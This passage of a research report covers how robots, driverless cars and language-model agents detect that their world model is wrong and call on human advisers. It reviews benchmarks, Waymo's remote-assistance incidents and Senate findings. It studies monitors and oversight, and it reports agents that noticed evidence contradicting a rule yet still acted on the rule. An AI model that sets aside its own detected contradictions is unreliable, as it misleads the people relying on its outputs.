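*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 environments. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (for "yield and request control"), includes three MiniGrid puzzles, 11 Procgen video games, and five CLIPort tasks, in which a simulated robot arm follows written instructions. The experts are agents trained on the test tasks, except in CLIPort, where the expert is a hand-written program. Control can switch to or from the expert at every step.

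A developer may use the agent and its training tasks to design a trigger, but not the expert or the test tasks. This imitates a robot that first meets its advisers after deployment. The agent may ask as often as it likes, but each step under the expert's control costs αR̄. Here R̄ is the expert's average reward per step, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an agent that always asks ends up with about zero. Danesh and colleagues test several prices and score each method by the area under the curve of reward against price. (This is a different quantity from the AUC used for monitors in earlier sections.)

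The rule against meeting the expert makes it hard to choose a threshold, so Danesh and colleagues set up a rehearsal:

1. They train a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks.
2. The weaker agent plays the part of the agent that needs help, and the original agent plays the expert.
3. The two work through the full set of training tasks with each candidate threshold.
4. The threshold with the best score goes into the real test.

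Developers can make the weaker agent about as bad as the real one will be only if they know roughly how the real one performs on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues also excluded environments where they could not train a suitable weaker agent, and they report that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of these. So the results from the remaining 19 may make the rehearsal look more reliable than it is.

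In a comparison of 23 methods across 19 environments, no method was best in more than three, so a ranking from one environment is a poor guide to another. Random requests, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more elaborate triggers in several environments. The best method had used the rehearsal in 14 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did best, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at each step. Confidence scores beat Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the earlier CoinRun experiment.

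Danesh and colleagues then looked for what was limiting the method. Choosing the threshold with full access to the test conditions made little difference in most environments, so the rehearsal was not the main problem. Replacing the threshold with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. A single score with a cut-off therefore seems too simple to capture when help is useful. The networks also did better in 15 environments when they were given the raw observations as well as the agent's internal activity, which fits the coin result.

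Where the response to an alarm can do damage, a monitor has to beat never asking for help as well as asking at random. In the stop-and-reset tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, the monitors never beat leaving the robot alone, yet they beat random alarms raised equally often in 5 of 15 comparisons. Even a deliberately reversed score, which raised the alarm when the arm was making progress, beat random alarms in all four of its comparisons. An unnecessary reset throws away a good run, while an unnecessary step by the CoinRun expert does little harm.

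### From a driving simulator to robots that call people

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated car that queries an expert when its models disagree. Each model in an ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path. The car chooses the path whose lowest estimate is highest, so a high estimate from one overconfident model is not enough to select a bad path. If the variance of the estimates for the chosen path is above a threshold, the car asks the expert for a demonstration, follows it and updates its models.

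The expert was the CARLA simulator's rule-based autopilot, which had also produced the training data. Those data came from one town and included no roundabouts or hills. Without asking for help, the cautious planner completed 42% of the roundabout trips, compared with 20% for a planner with a single model. When it could ask, its success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues did not compare this with asking at random moments, so the gain may have come mostly from having more data about roundabouts.

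They also examined 50 crashes for each type of planner. Disagreement four seconds before the crash was a useful warning, but the single model's own estimate was not. The autopilot could answer within those four seconds, but a person might need longer.

Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, used a real person as the expert. Their robot arm follows a policy learned from demonstrations. At each step, a learned simulator generates 200 possible futures, each 10 steps long. The monitor calls a person if these futures are on average too far from anything in the demonstrations, or if a failure classifier gives them a high enough score at five of the last 10 steps. The person then watches and decides whether to take over.

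The classifier learns without the robot having to fail. In the first round, a person supervises everything and steps in when something looks wrong. The states just before each intervention become examples of failure. After each round, the researchers retrain the policy, simulator and classifier on all the data.

They kept the number of interventions about the same for their monitor and the methods they compared it with. The main comparison was ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help when an ensemble of policies disagrees or when a learned estimate of risk is high. The table shows the success of the robot and the person together in the third round.

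| Task | Simulator and classifier | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% |

Liu and colleagues explain why the competing triggers made errors. One trigger, disagreement among an ensemble of policies, gave false alarms when the robot gripped or released an object, because people do this in different ways. A second used a fixed threshold on estimated risk, which tended to fall as a task progressed, so it gave too many false alarms early and missed failures near the end. A third, based on how well a network reproduces the camera image, missed failures that changed only a few pixels, such as a peg just outside its hole.

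The equal intervention counts exclude the first round, in which a person had to watch the robot with the new monitor all the time. The monitor also agreed only loosely with human judgement. Of all the steps that either the monitor or a fully attentive person marked as risky, both marked only 21% to 32%. For the best rival method, this overlap was 8% to 20%, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues did not test random requests for help.

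### Newer systems that call for help

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to many tasks with one shared world model. Its system, Sirius-Fleet, adjusts its threshold for flagging unfamiliar scenes as a robot improves, so a robot that needs few interventions raises fewer alarms. Robots and people together succeeded more than 95% of the time in both simulation and real tests. On five simulated tasks, Sirius-Fleet beat three other monitors at the same rate of intervention. The other monitors used fixed thresholds for tasks of very different difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

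*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, October 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate, from video and a written instruction, how much of a task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot calls for help if the estimate falls almost steadily over 75 steps and drops by at least 0.05, or if it shows no upward trend over 225 steps. The expert then finishes the run, and the robot trains on the recorded actions. The settings were the same for all eight tasks, four simulated and four real.

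In simulation, the expert was another trained policy, and on the real robot it was a person using remote control. Li and colleagues gave each trigger the same amount of expert data per round, then tested the robot without help. After two rounds, average success on the four real tasks rose from 49% to 64% with their trigger. It reached 55% with Diff-DAgger, a trigger based on the policy's own uncertainty, and 53% with ThriftyDAgger. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the lead over Diff-DAgger is only seven runs and could be due to chance.

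Li and colleagues also scored the robot and person together, but in the real tests the person did not always have to finish the task. A run counted as a success if an annotator judged that the situation was still recoverable when the alarm came, which shows only that a person could probably have helped.

A robot can also save human effort by asking for less help at a time. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a robot first asks a clarifying question and requests a physical takeover only if none of the actions its policy proposes would do the task. In a cup pick-and-place task, its intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.16 for a trigger based on ensemble disagreement and 0.10 for a person who watched and stepped in at will. In a block-insertion task, the rates were 0.05, 0.26 and 0.06. These rates count each question as one step of intervention, although a person may take much longer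 than one robot step to read and answer it.

### Monitoring a policy and monitoring a simulator

The experiments differ in what the monitor uses and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | What the monitor uses | Expert | Compared at equal effort with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Policy's confidence, or how unusual its inputs are | Trained agent | Random requests |
| Danesh and colleagues | The same kinds of score | Trained agent or program | Random requests, at an equal price |
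| Filos and colleagues | Disagreement about what an expert driver would do | Program | Nothing |
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Learned simulator and failure classifier | Person | Other triggers |
| Sirius-Fleet | Learned simulator, with checks for failure and unfamiliarity | People | Other triggers |
| Li and colleagues | Estimated progress | Trained policy or person | Other triggers |

Only the 2023 system and Sirius-Fleet use a simulator, and both use it to help check actions chosen by a policy, not to plan. So none of the six studies tests the whole safeguard. Beyond these six, Wang and colleagues reviewed monitors for use during operation and found only one study that tested a world model directly, Domberg and Schildbach's work on prediction errors.

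The results may not carry over to planners, whose search tends to find actions the simulator gets wrong. A monitor that works on a policy's ordinary actions could do worse on a planner's unusual ones. Sirius-Fleet's simulator also predicts the next scene from earlier scenes without using the robot's chosen action. Its predictions can show where a run is heading, but a planner can't use them to judge which of two actions is safer.

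A monitor that uses a simulator might do better in other cases, such as when a coin has moved. A world model that learns to reproduce images may represent the coin even when the coin doesn't affect the reward. But the coin covers few pixels, which Trinh and colleagues suggest as one explanation for Deep SVDD's weak result on game images.

Zhao (2026), in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, tested an agent that plans with a learned simulator, but without a person to help it. The agent controlled a simulated walking figure whose torso had become three or five times heavier. Detecting the change was fairly easy, but penalising unfamiliar plans did not improve the walking, because the penalty gave the planner no better action to choose. Retraining the main controller harmed its normal performance. Adding a set of small networks, each trained on one kind of change, to adjust the planner's actions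 improved the results for both weights, including when the same change came back later.

Each network could help only with a change it had already encountered. A person might recognise a new change, but could hardly specify a walking robot's joint movements many times a second. The agent would have to ask questions a person can answer, such as whether it is carrying a load or should sit down.

### What simulated experts leave out

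A simulated expert answers before the environment can change. Wang and colleagues measure intervention latency from the alert until a takeover or other response takes effect, and in CoinRun this is zero. Delay is much less of a problem in the tests with people because the tasks are slow. For example, a coffee pod stays where it is while someone reaches for the controls. Both papers on monitors that use simulators warn that faster tasks could be harder.

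The share of steps with a request also doesn't show how often a person has to switch attention. An agent that asks at random on 10% of 1,000 steps makes about 100 requests in roughly 90 separate interruptions, while a trigger that hands over 100 consecutive steps interrupts the person once. The benchmarks count both as the same amount of help, so random requests would probably look much worse with human advisers.

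YRC-Bench applies the same penalty to every request for help, but people get tired, and an adviser who has dismissed 50 false alarms may look less carefully at the next one. Danesh and colleagues list the fixed penalty among the limitations of their benchmark. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes alert overload and stale information among the ways monitoring can fail.

Simulated experts also know things that a person might not. The CoinRun expert, for example, had trained on levels with the coin in unusual places. A human adviser who sees the warehouse cart only through a camera may not notice the water on the floor, and could reasonably tell the cart to continue. If the cart sent its measured stopping distances along with the picture, the adviser would be more likely to find the cause.

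Finally, people make mistakes and differ from one another. Liu and colleagues (2023) had one person per task, and Sirius-Fleet had five operators. Those numbers are too small to show how much the results depend on who answers. If the adviser in the example at the start of this section succeeded in only 60% of the runs handed over, not 90%, handing over a random quarter of the runs would raise overall success from 50% to just 52.5%. If the monitor instead chose a quarter that the robot would have completed alone, overall success would fall to 40%.

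## What happens when driverless cars ask people for advice?

Driverless taxis ask people for help on public roads every day. When a car cannot resolve a situation with enough confidence, it sends a question to a person in an operations centre, often hundreds of miles away. The industry calls this remote assistance. Under a definition that an industry consortium published in 2023, summarised in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the person may offer information or advice, while the vehicle's software does the driving and decides how to carry out a suggestion. Interiano works for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks and was one of seven companies that answered questions from the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, sent a longer reply, signed by its head of operations, Ryan McNamara.

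### How a Waymo car asks a question

Waymo's cars ask for advice themselves, and advisers do not watch the cars for trouble. Each request goes to an available adviser who has passed a test for that type of question. According to McNamara, a car asks when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently go ahead alone.

According to Waymo's *Fleet response*, the adviser sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car has detected around it. The adviser can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. In most exchanges, the car asks a question and the adviser answers it. For example, if the cones at a building site are in an odd pattern, the car might ask which lane they close. Advisers can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to consider.

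The car keeps control of the steering and brakes, and it can reject a suggestion. McNamara cites a car that waited to take a proposed path because a cyclist was about to ride through it. The car also keeps working on the problem while it waits for advice, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an adviser answers. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. Waymo has one tool that lets a person move a car more directly, by prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

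Public documents seldom show why a car asked for advice. Events may have departed from its simulator's predictions, or its sensors may have given an unclear picture of a scene it could otherwise predict well. Waymo's word "ambiguous" covers both cases. The published examples, such as the cones, look more like unclear sensing. Robotaxis therefore provide better evidence about what happens after a machine asks than about how well a monitor detects a wrong simulator.

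Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 advisers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one adviser for every 43 cars, which is enough only if few cars need an answer at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asked an adviser to confirm that it was safe to cross and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

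Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The first traffic lights failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. From about 5 pm, the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and hurried to park its cars or bring them back. It resumed the service the next day, except where the power was still out.

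Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops, about two per car, that lasted two minutes or more and in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. This total overstates the number of cars stuck waiting for confirmation. Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by congestion and by other drivers, and that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop.

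In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63 stops, someone had to retrieve it. According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions*, people reported 63 cars stopped in intersections. These may be the same stops, described differently.

Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, so most crossings went well, but the failures happened on streets that were already jammed. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports testimony from Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department. She said police officers had to help move Waymo cars at four or more intersections, and that one of her staff phoned the company and spent nearly an hour on hold. Waymo later apologised for the communication problems.

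Accounts of the cause differ. CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Before Waymo gave its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered both possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, along with a third, that the advisers answered but the cars rejected all their suggestions.

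Smith is more interested in what a car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe resting place, he would accept the industry's label "level 4", meaning the car needs no person to take over. If it pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not, he thinks "level 3" is arguably the right label. Waiting at a junction is a reasonable fallback for one car that will get an answer in ten seconds, but a poor one when many cars do it for minutes at a time.

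The rule for asking compares the disruption a question causes with the harm that advice is likely to prevent. At noon, a confirmation took a few seconds. By 5:30 pm, waiting for one could block a junction, and the confirmation was no more useful than before because the cars could already recognise most dark lights. A car that had access to the queue length could have raised its threshold for asking, or parked.

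### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose that all 829 cars are on the road at once and each asks four questions an hour, while twenty advisers each answer one question every 30 seconds. All these figures are invented except the number of cars. The cars would ask 3,316 questions an hour and the advisers would answer 2,400, so the backlog would grow by 916 questions an hour.

- Questions: 829 × 4 = 3,316 an hour
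- Answers: 20 × 120 = 2,400 an hour

This leaves about 900 questions unanswered every hour. Someone who joined the queue after the first hour would wait 23 minutes.

In practice the queue would stop growing, because a car waiting at a junction asks no new questions. If each car asks four questions per hour of driving, the queue levels off when 600 cars are moving, since they ask 2,400 questions an hour, as many as the advisers can answer. The other 229 cars are then standing still, each waiting almost six minutes for an answer.

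The system jams abruptly once each car asks more than 2.9 questions an hour. At 2.5, the advisers would keep up, but above 2.9 the backlog lasts as long as the surge does. This may be why the San Francisco fleet ran normally for five hours and then got into trouble within an hour. The surge also began at about sunset, when junctions are darker and harder to interpret, although Waymo gives no reason for the timing.

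Hiring more advisers is expensive. In the example, 28 advisers could just keep up, but the extra eight would have little to do on an ordinary day. All the cars were asking about the same event, so a cheaper solution is for each to ask fewer questions. If each car asked only once an hour, seven advisers would be enough.

Waymo took this approach in its fixes. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars there have more context and need less confirmation. An internal alert also goes off when questions about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, which in effect monitors the whole fleet. A hundred such questions in ten minutes are strong evidence of a city-wide power cut, unlike a single question, and somebody can act on them before the queue forms.

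The order in which advisers answer also affects delays. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. If advisers take questions in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting for an answer. Smith suspects that much of the industry has inadequate systems for sorting requests when there are too many, and that this makes delays longer than the shortage of advisers alone would.

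As another precaution, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its advisers are. If they have too much to do, it can call in more of them, move work to another centre or take cars off the road. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes two academics who want regulators to require such planning. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, calls for backup remote staff in case of catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer, wants companies to prove they could handle an earthquake.

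### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came late. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an answer came promptly enough but was wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. (The NTSB, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

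Just before 8 am, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

A Waymo car sent an adviser in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the adviser replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

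Most of the safeguard worked. The car detected a situation it should not settle alone, stopped, and asked a clear question that a person could answer. The adviser then gave the wrong answer, for reasons the NTSB has not yet established, and the car accepted it.

Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions, but that did not help here, possibly because of the type of advice. A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors and find a cyclist in the way. But "No" was a statement about the bus. Once the car had accepted it, no rule prevented the car from passing the bus, and the road ahead was clear. The only evidence against the answer was whatever had made the car stop.

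Another invented example shows how much weight one answer can carry. Suppose the car's own evidence makes it 90% sure that the signals are on. Advisers correctly answer "No" for 98% of buses with their signals off, and wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with their signals on. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

The answer reverses the car's conclusion, but a 16% risk is far too high for driving past children who may be crossing the road. If a second adviser independently answered "No" too, the risk would fall to 0.4%. A second opinion would take a few more seconds, and it would be less useful if the picture was unclear, because both advisers might then make the same mistake.

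Waymo had already issued a recall, in this case a software update, over how its cars behaved around school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said it had finished the update on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA came after that date. NHTSA is now checking whether the update worked, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

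In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week, that none of the incidents involved a collision, and that Waymo does better around school buses than human drivers. He noted that human drivers in the Austin district had improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo had about two dozen violations there at the time.

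Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, which supports Peña's view that human drivers often break this rule. But Waymo has far fewer cars in Austin than there are human drivers, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus rather than the totals.

### What seven companies told the Senate

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on 31 March 2026, draws on the companies' letters and on later correspondence with them. The table combines information from both. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and adviser.

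| Company | What the adviser can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the car proposes | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the adviser, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path, or as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph | Not given |
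| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk. It cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. That claim applies when a person steers the car remotely, which only Tesla among the seven companies allows above walking pace. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how long a delay must be to make remote assistance dangerous.

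When a car has already stopped, the signal's travel time hardly matters. Most of the wait is the time it takes to find a free adviser and for the adviser to understand the scene and choose an answer. A delay of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to explain the Austin case, because the car had stopped for the bus before it asked for advice. Markey's office also wondered whether the adviser held a US driver's licence. This adviser was in Michigan, but about half of Waymo's advisers are in the Philippines, where the company requires only a local licence.

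How accurately people judge a scene under these conditions matters more, but there is little public evidence about it. Waymo's advisers take questions from a shared pool of cars, so each question comes from a street they weren't watching a moment earlier. Waymo rates them on correctness and handling time, and answering faster may make them less accurate. None of the seven letters gives the share of answers that were wrong. Tests with simulated experts can't supply this evidence, because a simulated expert doesn't have to catch up with the scene.

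Companies could measure this fairly easily. Waymo already trains its advisers on recordings of real events. It could add recordings with known answers, vary how much of the preceding minute the adviser sees and how many questions are waiting, and publish the error rates. The effect of long shifts is also worth measuring, since the companies' practices differ so much. Aurora's advisers work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

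All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help. Markey's office argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the cars really are. Waymo and May Mobility call it confidential business information and argue that publishing it would mislead people. May Mobility notes that companies count requests differently, and Waymo points out that its cars resolve most of their requests without human help. Waymo adds that its requests per mile have fallen over time.

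The companies are right that a raw count isn't very informative, but a few more figures would fix that. They could report the share of requests that an adviser answered, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the longest waits. Without figures like these, outsiders can't estimate the cars' false alarm rate or recall. Motional's data gives some idea of what such figures can show. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 the share was about 6%, which Motional credits to better lane changing and avoidance.

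The companies also disclosed little about accidents. Markey had asked about every crash or near miss in which advice played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, although both report crashes to NHTSA. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said when it published the findings that Markey had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was working on a law to regulate it.

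### Cars on closed freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, and within six months some of its cars had driven into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) includes Waymo's chronology of the incidents. On 11 April 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

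Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled the software on 3,871 cars. NHTSA received the first version of the recall report on 17 June, and an amended one on 2 July describes the remedy. The new software is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned closures and made "more Remote Assistance capability" available for cars that enter a zone. It began to resume freeway rides on 25 June.

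The recall report doesn't show whether any of the 13 cars asked for help. The added remote assistance suggests that the advisers couldn't do enough before, but it doesn't show that a car had sent them a question.

Waymo gives two possible reasons for the May entries. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, in which case nothing would have prompted them to ask about it. Or they may have given too much weight to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. In that case, a car might have detected the cones and still driven between them, and asking for advice could have helped if there was time for an answer.

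On a freeway, a driverless car often doesn't have time to ask a person for advice. At 65 mph it covers 29 metres a second, so an answer that takes ten seconds arrives after 290 metres. The car would have to slow down first, and stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. The new rule about reducing speed is useful even if the car never asks for advice, because slowing down leaves more time for any response.

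It would be better still if the car were told about the closure before it reached the ramp. The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them in advance. People can send such information to the whole fleet, as with the marking of blacked-out regions, so that no car has to detect the closure or ask about it. If a car still enters a closed lane, the operator has reason to keep the others away at once, because cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

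The problem continued after the June remedy. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports the next two incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101. On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too.

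CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV banned the cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment, even after the corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, including how its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In its published reasons, the DMV doesn't say whether the cars in November asked anyone for advice.

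CBS News also interviewed Elliot Slade, who was riding through San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their car entered a construction zone. He said there were signs and lights, and the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. Police chased the car, which left the freeway and pulled into a residential area. Waymo says that the November incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and that its cars still make more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

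### Waymo's crash record

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving, and its overall record is good. McNamara reports that over the first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. By November 2026 the company's figure was 95%, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but Waymo had also put more cars on the road.

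Crash rates leave out errors that don't end in a crash, such as passing a school bus. Scripps News cites a June 2026 CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Waymo provides half a million rides a week, so CNN's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true.

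We also can't learn much about freeways from the early crash figures. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about three months when McNamara wrote his letter, so most of the 127 million miles were probably on city streets, where a car can usually stop and wait for an answer.

An overall crash rate can't show how much the advisers affect safety. The cars might be nearly as safe without them, or the advisers might prevent many of the worst mistakes. Waymo logs every exchange between car and adviser, so it could compare what happened in similar situations when the car did and didn't get an answer.

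## Do language-model agents notice when their picture of the environment is wrong?

Software agents built on language models can also act on a wrong simulator. The agent reads a description of its situation, writes some reasoning and issues an action, such as a command, a click or a move in a game. It then receives the result as text or an image and repeats the cycle. The agent has to predict what its actions will do, but the part that makes these predictions is often harder to locate than in a robot.

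### Where the simulator is

In the simplest case, the simulator is in the agent's own reasoning. An agent in a puzzle game may write that clicking a green block removes it, and then plan on that basis. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, describe such a picture as a list of rules. When a rule's condition holds for the current state and action, its effect gives the new value of some part of the state. There is a mismatch when the agent has accepted a rule with a wrong condition or effect, and isn't just trying it out. Nothing computes a residual between prediction and outcome, so somebody has to read the reasoning and compare it with what happened, although many rules never appear in the written reasoning.

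An agent can also try an action first in a separate world model, such as a video generator or a copy of the game. A mismatch is then a difference between what the world model predicts and what happens in the environment, as with a robot. But even when the world model is accurate, the agent can run the wrong simulation or misread the result.

An agent can also write its rules for the environment as a program that takes a state and an action and returns a prediction. Other software can then run the program at every step and compare the prediction with the actual result. Mismatches are easy to find because each one is a specific prediction that failed.

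### Keeping a rule despite the evidence

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested simulators of the first kind, which an agent holds in its reasoning. The benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unknown rules. A player first explores a world with no goal and may reset it at any time. The player then gets one of three tasks: fill in a hidden part of an image, reach a target arrangement, or find the moment when a rule changes.

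The last task is the closest to what a monitor does. Naming the exact step of the change earns full marks, naming a later step earns partial marks, and naming an earlier one earns none, so the score penalises both delay and false alarms.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five reasoning models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better on all three tasks. However, the comparison favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. On a question marked right or wrong, the human score is perfect once about a quarter of people answer correctly.

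The models' written reasoning is more informative than the scores. Especially in the hidden-image task, a model sometimes recognised that what it saw contradicted a rule it had learned, but still used the rule to answer. Better detection wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the model had already detected the contradiction. The paper's main text illustrates this behaviour but doesn't report how often it happened.

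The models also did less to expose their own errors. Resetting the world and waiting a step made up 25% of the distinct actions people tried, but under 7% for every model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people repeated much more of what they had just done than the models did. Repeating a sequence with one change is a controlled experiment, like making the warehouse cart stop hard in an open aisle. Warrier and colleagues think this explains part of the gap, though they haven't shown that more resets would raise the models' scores.

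### People and newer agents in the same games

Agents have since improved a great deal. With a good harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools, they now solve nearly all the public games in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played these games, and compared 144 of their successful runs with 119 successful runs by agents with harnesses.

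| Event | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a rule | 15, of which 11 corrected | 593, of which 451 corrected |
| Failed attempts at a goal | 1,002, of which 916 recovered | 822, of which 728 recovered |
| Statements of not understanding a rule | 79 | 29 |
| Occasions when the goal was unclear | 57 | 83 |

People corrected 73% of their wrong conclusions, and agents corrected 76%. Both rates are probably too high for all runs, because players who never gave up a wrong rule were more likely to lose and so be left out of the data. Agents won despite the 142 errors they left uncorrected, so many of those errors may not have affected their choice of action.

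Agents had about five recorded wrong conclusions per run, and people had one in every ten runs. These totals are harder to compare because, as Liu and colleagues point out, agents put their rules into reasoning, notes and code, where an annotator can check them, while people leave much of their thinking unsaid.

The third row of the table matters most for asking, because a player who says "I don't understand this rule" has found a good moment for a question. People said so about five times for each wrong conclusion, and agents about once for every 20 wrong conclusions. The gap is large, though differences in what gets written down also affect it. Agents were also quicker to propose an answer. When the goal was unclear, they named at least one candidate in 79 of 83 cases, compared with 36 of 57 for people. A list of candidates could make a good question for an adviser, provided the agent asks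 before it settles on one.

### A world model that confirms the guess

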